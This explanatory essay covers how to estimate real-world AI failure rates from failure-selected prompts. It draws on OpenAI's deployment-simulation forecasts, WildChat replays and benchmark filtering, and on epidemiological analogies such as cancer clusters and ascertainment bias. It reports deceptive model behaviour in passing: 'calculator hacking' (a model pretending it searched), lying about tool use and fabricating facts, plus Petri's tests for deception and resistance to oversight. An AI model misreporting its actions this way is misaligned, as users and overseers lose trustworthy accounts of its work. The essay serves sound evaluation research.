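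The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the failure rates used to check them. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Across the 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The previous model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors are roughly ten times bigger.

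The team then compared its simulation method with Challenging Prompts on a simpler task, predicting whether a failure would become more or less common with the next model. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7, about the same as guessing at random. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on that test, so it could not predict a direction. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a much narrower lead on a very small sample.

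To compare the sizes of the forecasts, the team used a standard score for predicted probabilities. If a forecast gives a failure probability $p$ and the grader then finds $K$ failures in $N$ replies, the loss per reply is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower loss means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Simulation had a lower loss than the fitted Challenging Prompts forecasts in 6 of 9 categories. The team tested the average difference in loss by trying all 512 ways of flipping the signs of the nine category differences. In 24 of them, the average favored simulation at least as much as the real average did, giving a p-value of 0.047.

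With the April forecasts as registered, simulation had won in 8 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in how it had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. Williams and colleagues therefore write that the final comparison "should not be described as confirmatory". They were right to make the correction, but because the result changed so much, it is modest evidence that simulation beats a well-calibrated baseline. The evidence against using uncalibrated rates from selected prompts is far stronger, because those rates are wrong by a factor of hundreds.

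Simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test did not support the team's main hypothesis (p = 0.66). A few common failures decided the result. Simulation correctly forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools (198 per 100,000 forecast, 207 actual). But it forecast only 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 when the actual rate was 322, while the simpler method forecast 268. Simulation's advantage on lying about tools and its disadvantage on fabricated facts almost cancelled out.

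Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It had the smaller error in only 3 of the 9 stable categories. A company most needs to know about the categories that change, but it can't identify them until after the release. A forecast of no change is also bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed.

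The previous model's rates are also measurements of real use, so this comparison is between two forecasts based on random samples. For failures whose rates change slowly, last month's measured rate may be all a company needs, but it can't help with a failure that is new to the next model.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

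A forecast like this can fail because GPT-5.4's users wrote different prompts from GPT-5.2's users, or because the simulation ran the model under different conditions from the live service. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Write $r_{5.2}$ for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{5.4}$ for its simulated rate on its own conversations, and $q$ for its rate in real use. Then

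$$\frac{r_{5.2}}{q} = \frac{r_{5.2}}{r_{5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4}}{q}$$

The ratio $r_{5.2}/r_{5.4}$ measures the effect of the change in prompts, and $r_{5.4}/q$ measures the effect of the unrealistic conditions. These effects can offset each other. Most of the largest errors came from the unrealistic conditions. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

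The factor of 2.5 can be compared with the inflation factors above because both measure the error from estimating a failure rate on prompts that differ from those in real use. A random sample of the previous model's conversations gave a rate that was off by a factor of 2.5 at worst, while prompts selected for failure usually gave a rate that was off by a factor of hundreds.

Williams and colleagues suspect that much of the error from unrealistic conditions arose because they ran the model through different software from the live service, a difference they have since fixed. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The team had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At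 first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

The team also searched for kinds of failure that nobody had defined yet. Calculator hacking had been one of these when it appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that its automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, the team calculated how common a new failure would have to be for the audit of real conversations to be likely to find it. It assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, with a 5% chance of missing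 any of them. The threshold $\theta$ is then the smallest prevalence for which

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

This gives 0.00286%, or an average of 20 cases in the sample. The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4. That result depends on the assumption that the audit detects every kind of failure that occurs ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which was common in GPT-5.1. The simulations used smaller samples, and OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

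### A random sample of old conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, recorded with consent from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many are very short, and about 3% contain only a greeting. The team had three newer models write a new last reply to each of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. The resulting failure rates differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team replayed recent ChatGPT conversations.

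The WildChat rates were usually within a factor of three, even though the conversations were years old and came from volunteers using much weaker models. The team had sampled those conversations at random. Challenging Prompts came from ChatGPT's own users, but OpenAI had selected them for failure, and the resulting rates were typically wrong by a factor of hundreds. For ordinary chat, avoiding selection for failure seems to matter far more than having the right users or recent data.

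Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the limits of this substitute with two additional models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65, lower than for recent conversations. WildChat did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though no model in the original conversations had behaved that way. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely linked to work with tools than for the rest. People in 2023 were not giving chatbots long tasks to carry out, so WildChat had few such tasks to replay with a newer model.

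### Can a ranking survive when the rates are wrong?

A search that overstates every model's failure rate by the same factor still ranks the models correctly. For two models A and B with prevalences $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, rates on selected prompts $s_A$ and $s_B$, and inflation factors $I_A$ and $I_B$,

$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} \times \frac{I_A}{I_B}$$

The ranking is correct as long as the models differ more in prevalence than their inflation factors differ in the opposite direction. It should therefore be reliable for models with very different prevalences but not for models with similar ones.

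OpenAI's successive models are similar, and Challenging Prompts often put them in the wrong order. On hate, GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts and GPT-5 on 11.7%, but in real use GPT-5.4's failure rate was more than three times GPT-5's. Comparing each pair of the four models in every category except extremism gives 48 comparisons, and Challenging Prompts got the order right in 29 of them, based on the published rates. Some of the errors involve models whose real rates were almost equal, where a wrong order does little harm.

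Sheahan and Carroll compared models that differ much more. They had 15 models from four companies answer a random sample of 10,000 everyday prompts from WildChat, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that writes long artificial conversations designed to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973 (1 means an identical order) and agreement on 53 of the 55 pairs.

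Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations for the agreement, and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement reveals little about the rare and dangerous behaviour Petri was built to find. The spread of the models probably also increased the agreement, because newer models tended to do better on both measures, and any two sets of scores that improve over time will tend to agree.

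The comparison itself has some weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. They also worried that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge, o3, produced almost the same order. More importantly, neither ranking comes from the real use of all these models, since no company can see its competitors' conversations.

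Real rates were available for OpenAI's own models, and the agreement was weaker there. Sheahan and Carroll ranked those models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. So even random sampling does not reliably order similar models when the failures are rare and the conversations are old. On failure-selected prompts, a large gap between two very different models is decent evidence about which one fails more often, but a small gap between two versions of the same model is poor evidence. Neither gap measures how much the failure rates differ in real use.

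### Searches with smaller inflation factors

Some searches inflate the rate much less. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset or frustrated. In one case, a user grew annoyed after waiting hours for background work that the model had promised but could not do. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

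If the flagged conversations were compared with all the others, the inflation factor is slightly below two, because prevalence is measured over all conversations, including the flagged ones. The factor is small because people get upset for many reasons unrelated to the model, and often don't notice when a model has misled them. The filter is therefore slow at finding any one rare failure. If it doubled the rate of a failure with a prevalence of 0.02%, a reviewer would still have to read about 2,500 flagged conversations to find one case, compared with 5,000 unflagged ones. With Challenging Prompts, by contrast, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violence about once every six prompts. A high inflation factor makes a search find failures quickly, but it also makes the search's failure rate a bad estimate of prevalence.

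The search in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows population mismatch with almost no chance inflation. Hu and colleagues took 241 multiple-choice questions that the model Qwen3-32B answered correctly and generated rewrites meant to keep the same meaning. They scored how likely each rewrite was to make the model answer wrongly, using a formula based on the model's internal activity that they had fixed in advance on other questions. Over three further rounds, they made new rewrites of the highest-scoring ones and kept the four with the highest scores for each question, without checking whether the model's answers were right.

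In the final check, the model failed on 12.6% of the rewrites selected at the start, and on 15.7%, 18.1% and 20.0% of those selected after each later round. The search never used the answers, so it could not have selected a rewrite because the model happened to fail on it. The failure rate still rose, as the search moved towards rewrites that were harder for the model.

The model failed on 12 of 482 rewrites in a control group (2.5%), so its failure rate on the final selection was eight times as high. That ratio overstates the inflation factor, because Hu and colleagues chose the controls for their low scores instead of at random. In an earlier experiment, the same model failed on 8.1% of rewrites of other questions from the same exam. The rate on the final selection was only about two and a half times that figure, though the two sets of rewrites were made in different ways. Hu and colleagues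 caution that their totals don't estimate how often an unselected rewrite would fail.

### Benchmarks built from failures

Researchers who build benchmarks often select questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the side effects of one filtering method, AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the questions, then removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

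On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. That model had originally failed on about 9% of the questions, so its failure rate rose at least sixfold. A failure rate that starts at 9% can grow by a factor of 11 at most, because it can't exceed 100%. The much larger factors in OpenAI's data are possible only because those failures are so rare in real use.

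The models' ranking also depended on which model was used to filter the questions, and a model nearly always fell several places when it was the one used. Part of this instability may be noise, since scores on the hardest questions were close together. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some apparent failures may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions.

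The same kind of selection also produced the low launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1.

A newer benchmark shows that selecting for failure doesn't always produce a high failure rate. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then added close variants, for a total of 544 questions, and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

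The selection rule helps explain the high scores. Each question had 20 chances to cause a mistake, so a question that every model got right 98% of the time had a 33% chance of being kept. Some of the models tested in November were probably also better than the five used to filter questions in May and June. The 2% to 4% of wrong answers doesn't measure how often these models fail at easy tasks in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues drew their categories partly from embarrassing mistakes that had spread on social media and kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

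## What does medicine know about rates measured after cases were noticed?

Like a tester with an index case, epidemiologists often ask how common a disease is in a wider group only after someone has noticed several people with it. They have a long record of investigations that began this way. Geneticists have a related problem, because they usually find a family with an inherited disease through a member who already has it. They have a correction for this that works under one stated condition.

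### Drawing the target around the shots

US state health departments hear of more than 1,000 suspected cancer clusters a year, according to *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022), which two federal health agencies published. Most inquiries come from residents, doctors or local groups, and most callers suspect an environmental cause, such as a factory or a landfill.

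The statistical risk here is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. A man fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and presents it as proof of his aim. The holes are real, but he chose the target's position and size after seeing where the bullets landed.

Suppose a disease strikes purely at random in a country with 1,000 equal towns, and each town expects one case every ten years. The number of cases in a town then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. With an expected count of $\lambda$, the chance of at least five cases is

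$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For $\lambda = 1$, the probability that a town has five or more cases is 0.37%. Among 1,000 such towns, chance alone produces between three and four with that many cases on average, and there is a 97% chance of at least one. Finding one such town among the 1,000 is therefore not strong evidence that something is wrong there.

Suppose the residents of one such town notice that all five patients live in its northern half and fell ill within the same five years.

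| What the residents count | Cases | Expected | Ratio | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town, ten years | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 273 |
| Northern half, ten years | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Northern half, five years | 5 | 0.25 | 20 | 1 in 151,000 |

Each new boundary removes healthy people or years without cases and keeps every patient, so the ratio can only rise. Considering more diseases also makes an apparent cluster more likely. If any of ten diseases would have alarmed the residents equally, there are 10,000 combinations of town and disease, and about 37 will have five or more cases by chance. Residents can also add diseases to the list after noticing the cases. If they add a neighbour's brain tumour to the five leukaemias, the observed count rises by one, but a fair comparison must also add the number of brain tumours normally expected in the town to the expected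 count.

### How many other places could have reported a cluster?

Nobody knows how many towns, diseases and periods could have prompted a report. Coory, Wills and Barnett (2009), in *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster*, call these silent multiple comparisons. They reanalyse two Australian clusters to show how much the results depend on the guessed number of comparisons.

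In the Illawarra area, 12 people had leukaemia where the general rate predicted 3.49. The ratio of observed to expected cases, called the standardised incidence ratio, was 3.44, with a p-value of 0.00056. For $n$ comparisons, a common adjustment is

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The suspected cause was benzene from a local plant. About 50 Australian cities have a factory that produces benzene, and adjusting for 50 comparisons gives a p-value of 0.028, so the excess remains significant. Adjusting for all 647 local government areas gives 0.304, which is not significant, and the data can't show which adjustment is right.

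The other cluster was ten cases of breast cancer at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's studios in Brisbane, where 1.6 were expected. The investigating panel reasoned that Australia's women of working age could be divided into about 40,000 groups the size of this workforce. Adjusting for that many comparisons raises the p-value from 0.000014 to 0.44. As Coory and colleagues point out, the panel could just as well have counted only the groups in Brisbane, or increased the number of comparisons to cover other cancers and periods.

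They prefer a Bayesian treatment, in which the investigator states a belief about the true ratio before looking at the count. If that belief takes the form of a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then after $O$ observed and $E$ expected cases it becomes

$$\text{Gamma}(\alpha + O,\ \beta + E)$$

For Illawarra, the local inquiry had all but ruled out a common cause, because benzene in the air averaged about a thousandth of the level linked to leukaemia in workers. Coory and colleagues therefore chose a sceptical prior, with $\alpha = 24.04$ and $\beta = 23.04$, which puts the true ratio between 0.67 and 1.5 with 95% probability. The most likely ratio then falls from 3.44 to

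$$\frac{24.04 + 12 - 1}{23.04 + 3.49} = 1.32$$

with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.84, which no longer excludes a ratio of 1.

They thought a looser prior was reasonable for the Brisbane studios, where the panel still suspected an unidentified cause. That prior gives a most likely ratio of 3.56, with an interval of 2.04 to 6.27. The sceptical prior would have lowered the ratio to 1.36, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.91.

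Coory and colleagues concede that their method is as subjective as guessing the number of comparisons, and argue that it at least makes the judgement explicit. That is a real advantage, but the sceptical prior carries about as much weight as earlier data with 24 cases where 23 were expected. Illawarra had only 12 cases, so the result mostly reflects what the investigators already believed.

Testers who browse chatbot logs for anything odd have to make the same guess. If they would have reported any of 50 kinds of fault in any of 20 subject areas, a chance run of failures could have caught their attention in any of 1,000 places, but the final report mentions only one.

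### Who counts as a case?

Investigators can define cases narrowly or broadly. *Disease Clusters*, a training text from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), gives the example of an infection that resembles measles. A narrow definition might cover children with a fever, a cough and a measles-like rash, while a broad one might cover everybody with a fever. The narrow definition can miss related cases, but the broad one makes it harder to find an explanation because a mixed group of illnesses is less likely to have one cause. ATSDR generally advises using broad definitions when good evidence already links several diseases to one exposure, as it does for cigarettes and radiation.

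The official 2013 definition of a cancer cluster covered any greater-than-expected number of cancer cases in a group of people, an area and a period. In the 2022 guidelines, Foster and colleagues narrowed it by requiring the cases to be of the same cancer or of cancers with related causes. Goodman, LaKind and colleagues (2014), in *Cancer Cluster Investigations*, note that even acute lymphoblastic leukaemias, which share one diagnostic code, may include several molecular types with different causes.

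The other parts of the definition set limits of person, place and time, such as age or sex, a county line or the reach of a water supply, and a start and end date. Residents tend to draw the boundary around the patients they know, which can leave out healthy people who had the same exposure. Goodman and colleagues warn that this can make a cluster appear where none exists, or hide a true one by leaving out patients the residents had not heard of.

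### Churchill County

In July 2000 a health worker in Churchill County, Nevada, told state officials that several local children had recently developed leukaemia. The county had about 26,000 people. Rubin, Holmes and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Childhood Leukemia in Churchill County, Nevada*, describe the investigation that followed, which went into more detail than any previous study of a cancer cluster. The number of cases depended on the definition:

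| Case definition | Children |
|---|---|
| Acute leukaemia diagnosed from 1997 to 2002, lived in the county at diagnosis or earlier | 16 |
| The same, but living in the county at diagnosis | 10 |
| Aged 6 or under, one subtype of leukaemia, at least six months' residence before diagnosis | 9 |

At the statewide rate, a county of that size would expect fewer than two cases. Comparing that figure with the 16 is slightly unfair, because six of the children had moved away before their diagnosis, while the expected number covers only residents. State officials had also searched for cases because the cancer registry lagged, and they presumably did not search as hard in other counties.

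The narrower definition also changed what the investigators found when they looked for a cause. They compared the children with leukaemia with healthy local children, testing their blood and urine for 139 chemicals. Under the broad definition, a rise of one standard deviation in blood ethylbenzene, a component of fuel, was associated with 2.67 times the odds of being a case (95% interval 1.04 to 6.84). Under the narrower definition, the estimated association was more than twice as strong, at 6.13 times the odds, but much less certain (95% interval 1.29 to 29.00).

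Rubin and colleagues did not conclude that ethylbenzene was the cause. They had made thousands of comparisons and expected some to look significant by chance. They had also taken the blood samples after the children fell ill. When they compared whole families instead of children, the association nearly vanished under both definitions. They found no exposure that could explain the leukaemias.

Other researchers drew the boundaries differently. *Population mixing and childhood leukaemia* counts ten cases in the county in 2000 and 2001, when fewer than one was expected. *Comparison of Size and Geography of Airborne Tungsten Particles* considers only Fallon, the county's main town, whose roughly 2,500 children and teenagers would normally have one case every ten years.

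Chance is still a poor explanation. *Overlooked in Fallon?* (Daughton, 2005) cites an analysis which found that chance would produce such a cluster somewhere in the United States less than once in 20,000 years. Even if any of 100 diseases would have caused equal alarm, chance would produce such a cluster of one of them only about once in 200 years. But a real excess in Churchill County can't be used to estimate how common childhood leukaemia is in the rest of Nevada.

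### What twenty years of investigations found

Churchill County was an unusually strong cluster. To see how investigations usually end, Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012) searched the literature and contacted health departments in all 50 states for reports on suspected community clusters since 1990. In *Cancer clusters in the USA*, they report finding 428 investigations covering 567 cancer categories, about half of which were "all cancers".

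Investigators confirmed an excess in 72 of the 567 categories, or 13%. They linked three of these to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause in only one investigation. That investigation was of cancer of the lining of the lung around Charleston, South Carolina, where 12 of 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that asbestos in shipyards caused this cancer.

The other two links are weaker. In Woburn, Massachusetts, researchers found a trend linking childhood leukaemia to contaminated well water only for the mother's pregnancy, one of the four periods they examined. In Dover Township, New Jersey, researchers found associations only for girls, whereas the excess of leukaemia in Woburn had been only in boys. Splitting the data by sex and period makes a chance link more likely, although it doesn't prove that either link was due to chance.

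Some of the 72 confirmed excesses behind the 13% are probably due to chance. Confirmation usually meant a statistically significant excess of the cancer named in the original complaint. A conventional test would find such an excess by chance in about 2.5% of places picked at random. It would find one more often in places picked because residents had already noticed cases, since those cases stay in the count. However, the review covers only public reports, and New York did many investigations that it never published.

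At a national conference on clusters in 1989, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman predicted that studying them would give poor results. In a paper published the next year, he argued that individual clusters are too small to learn much from, often mix different diseases and rarely come with good exposure data. Publicity can distort what people report, and investigators choose the population to study after seeing the cases. Clapp (2009), in *Disease clusters*, quotes Rothman's conclusion that "no new statistical methodologies are needed" to refine such studies.

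Raymond Neutra, another epidemiologist, replied in defence of cluster investigations. He thought health agencies should have trained staff who respond promptly and look at both the disease and whatever in the environment worries the residents. Goodman, LaKind and colleagues add that investigators may find a hazard worth fixing even if it didn't cause the cancers, and that an agency that ignores reports could miss the rare cluster with a discoverable cause.

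The record since 1990 supports Rothman's doubts about finding causes, at least for residential clusters. Investigators have found causes more often when patients shared an unusual exposure and had a rare disease. Coory and colleagues mention a liver cancer caused by vinyl chloride and a vaginal cancer in women whose mothers had taken a synthetic hormone. Neutra's argument doesn't depend on finding many causes. It applies well to AI developers, because a user's report of a dangerous reply deserves investigation even if no one can say how common such replies are.

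The 2022 guidelines try to serve both purposes. They are recommendations, so states can adapt them. Foster and colleagues ask health departments to:

- record each inquiry on a standard form, including the cancers, ages, area and period, and how the caller learned of the cases;
- compare observed with expected cases, and use a set of ten criteria about the cancers and the local environment to decide whether to investigate further;
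- send the caller a written summary if none of the criteria are met, and keep watching the area;
- monitor cancer rates routinely instead of waiting for complaints, which about half of the agencies surveyed already did.

Routine monitoring is the best answer to the sharpshooter problem, provided that officials define the areas before looking at the data and include those with no apparent excess. Some excesses will still occur by chance. If officials tested 3,000 counties for one cancer, about 75 would exceed the usual threshold by chance, but the officials would know that they had made 3,000 comparisons.

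### Families found through a patient

Geneticists want to know how likely a child in an affected family is to inherit a disease. They usually find such families through a patient, whom they call the proband or index patient, so families with no affected children never enter the study. The resulting error is called ascertainment bias.

In a hypothetical example, 1,600 couples have two children each. Both parents in every couple carry a disease that each child has a 25% chance of inheriting. A clinic sees one in every 100 affected children.

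| Affected children in the family | All families | Families the clinic finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 |

Ten of the 16 children in the clinic's eight families are affected, which gives an estimated risk of 62.5%, two and a half times the true figure.

The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg proposed a remedy in the early twentieth century, which is to leave the index patient out and count only the brothers and sisters. If a family has $s$ children, $r$ of them affected, the estimate is

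$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum (r-1)}{\sum (s-1)} = \frac{6 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{8 \times 1} = 25\%$$

This works exactly when a family's chance of being found is proportional to its number of affected children, a condition called single ascertainment. A family with two patients is then twice as likely to come to the clinic's attention as a family with one. For families of size $s$, the average number of affected siblings among the families found is

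$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(r-1)]}{\mathbb{E}[r]} = \frac{s(s-1)p^2}{sp} = (s-1)\,p$$

The siblings of an index patient have the disease at the true rate, and only the index patient is a biased observation. *The essence of single ascertainment* gives a more general rule, which in the classical case is to divide the likelihood of the data by the prevalence of the trait. In this example, the division cancels the one factor of $p$ that the index patient contributes.

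The correction can also be too large. Suppose the clinic saw all 800 affected children, and researchers listed each of the 700 affected families once. The uncorrected risk would be 800 out of 1,400, or 57%. Leaving out one patient per family would give 100 out of 700, or 14%, which is well below the true risk because families with two patients are no longer more likely to be found than families with one. Weinberg's full method counts a family once for every patient through whom the clinic found it. The 100 families with two patients then count twice, and the estimate is 200 out of 800, or 25% again.

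R. A. Fisher took up the problem in a 1934 paper, *The effect of methods of ascertainment upon the estimation of frequencies*. The right estimate depends on how families enter the study, so the analysis has to include a model of that process. In the usual model, the clinic finds each patient independently with probability $k$, and a family with $r$ patients enters the study with probability

$$1 - (1-k)^r$$

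This is close to $kr$ when $k$ is small, and leaving out one patient per family then works. But that method overcorrects when $k$ is 1, because every family with a patient enters.

Geneticists often use the simple correction anyway. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* examines how biased this correction becomes when single ascertainment doesn't hold. The paper compares it with the uncorrected proportion and with a method that conditions on the disease status of everyone in the family. The uncorrected proportion is wrong under every way of finding families that the paper considers.

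*Exploration of molecular genetic etiology for Korean cochlear implantees* used Weinberg's method to estimate how often siblings of people with severe hearing loss are also affected, and counted identical twins as one observation. Testers who collect failing prompts often have near-copies of the same text, which likewise give little more information than one prompt.

### Diabetes genes outside the clinic

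Leaving out the index patient fixes the bias within a family, but the families themselves may still be unusual. Mirshahi, Colclough and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced penetrance of MODY-associated HNF1A/HNF4A variants but not GCK variants*, studied three genes behind most cases of an inherited diabetes that typically begins before age 25. They compared the penetrance of harmful variants (the share of carriers who develop the condition) among patients referred for genetic testing, the patients' relatives, and carriers found by sequencing two large groups not selected for suspected inherited diabetes.

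| How the carriers entered the study | *HNF1A*: diabetes by age 40 | *HNF4A*: diabetes by age 40 | *GCK*: mildly raised blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred patients | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Their relatives | 86% | 76% | 96% |
| Patients of a US health system | 49% | 5% | 89% |
| Volunteers in UK Biobank | 32% | 17% | 96% |

For *HNF1A*, leaving out the index patients and counting only their relatives lowers the estimate from 98% to 86%, which is still nearly three times the rate among UK Biobank volunteers. The relatives were tested through routine clinical care, so those with symptoms may have been more likely to get a test.

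The unselected groups contained few carriers, so the 32% rests on 22 people and has a 95% interval of 17% to 55%. In *Population Prevalence, Penetrance, and Mortality for Genetically Confirmed MODY* (2025), Sharp, Colclough and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than twice as many UK Biobank participants and found that 42% of *HNF1A* carriers had diabetes by age 40. UK Biobank has its own bias, because it recruited volunteers aged 40 to 70 who tend to be healthier than average. Mirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered their estimate.

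The gap appears even for a single variant of *HNF4A*, so it can't be explained entirely by clinics seeing people with more harmful variants. *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants* reports that the variant's estimated penetrance was up to 75% by age 40 in an earlier study of diabetes patients and their families, while the minimum estimate from UK Biobank was under 10%.

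Mirshahi and colleagues think the groups differ in other causes of diabetes, which would raise the risk for carriers and non-carriers alike. They found that carrying an *HNF1A* variant multiplied the risk by 11 among relatives, 4 in the health system and 16 in UK Biobank. They call these figures broadly similar, which seems too strong because the intervals for the last two don't overlap. The *HNF4A* figures for the same groups, 8, 4 and 8, are more alike. Sharp and colleagues support the explanation more directly. They found that among carriers of variants in genes other than *GCK*, those with a diabetic parent had about two and a half times the risk of the rest, and people from families with many cases are more likely to have a diabetic parent.

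*GCK* is the exception because its variants reset the level at which the body regulates blood sugar, and other causes make little difference to that level. A model failure could behave like this if a phrase triggered it in almost any conversation. Testers would measure about the same failure rate on prompts containing the phrase, regardless of where the prompts came from. How common the failure was overall would still depend on how often users wrote the phrase. Sharp and colleagues found a harmful *GCK* variant in only 1 of 2,787 people, and even among people with diabetes or raised blood sugar, only about 1 in 1,000 had one.

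### A case definition for invented court rulings

A team that finds a chatbot inventing a court ruling can write its case definition as an epidemiologist would, with limits on who, where and when. The people might be all users of the chatbot except the company's employees. The place might be the public chat service, leaving out programs that call the model directly. The time might be a named month, with one model version. The unit of count is one reply. The team can then define the failure itself in two ways:

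| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | The reply presents a ruling as real, and a named legal database has no such ruling | The reply credits a court with a decision it did not make, including a real ruling whose outcome the reply misstates |
| Does not count | The user asked for a fictional ruling, or the reply labels it as hypothetical | The same |

Neither definition is limited to tenant-landlord disputes, where the index case came up, because the team has no reason yet to think the subject matters. Every narrow failure is also a broad one, so the team can grade each reply once and report both rates. To estimate prevalence, the team would fix both definitions and apply them to a fresh sample.

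ATSDR's advice about common causes suggests emphasising the broad rate when the failures it covers share a cause. If the model misstates real rulings for the same reason that it invents others, one fix may reduce both, and the broad rate measures the whole problem. If the causes differ, the broad rate could stay flat while one failure falls and the other rises.

The comparison with disease breaks down because prompts have no natural census. Public health officials can look up how many children live in a county and how many cancers the state normally records. The closest equivalent for prompts is a company's logs, which cover only its own service. Prompts also don't come in natural families. A tester decides how many variations of a prompt to write and how far they stray from the original, whereas a geneticist has no say in how many children parents have. If a team adds the index case to its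 200 similar prompts, 60 of which failed, it gets 61 out of 201, or 30.3%. Weinberg's correction brings that back to 30.0%, which is still 1,500 times the prevalence of 0.02%.

On the other hand, causes are much easier to look for in a model than they were in Nevada, because a tester can rerun the model as long as the same version stays available. The tester can run the index prompt a thousand times to estimate its elicitation probability, then replace the landlord with an employer or remove the request for a citation, and see whether the failure rate changes. Investigators in Churchill County had no way to observe whether the same children would have fallen ill without the jet fuel.

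## Can the rate be corrected from the data that revealed the failure?

New data isn't always available. A company may have retired the model version that failed, or a team may have spent its budget on the search. It would then help to work out from the search results how far to lower the estimated failure rate. Statisticians attempt this in selective inference, which deals with questions that an analyst picks by looking at the data, such as the true failure rate of a prompt that was chosen because it had just failed more than the others.

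*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews these methods. In the paper, "double dipping" means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The statistician Leo Breiman called this practice "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

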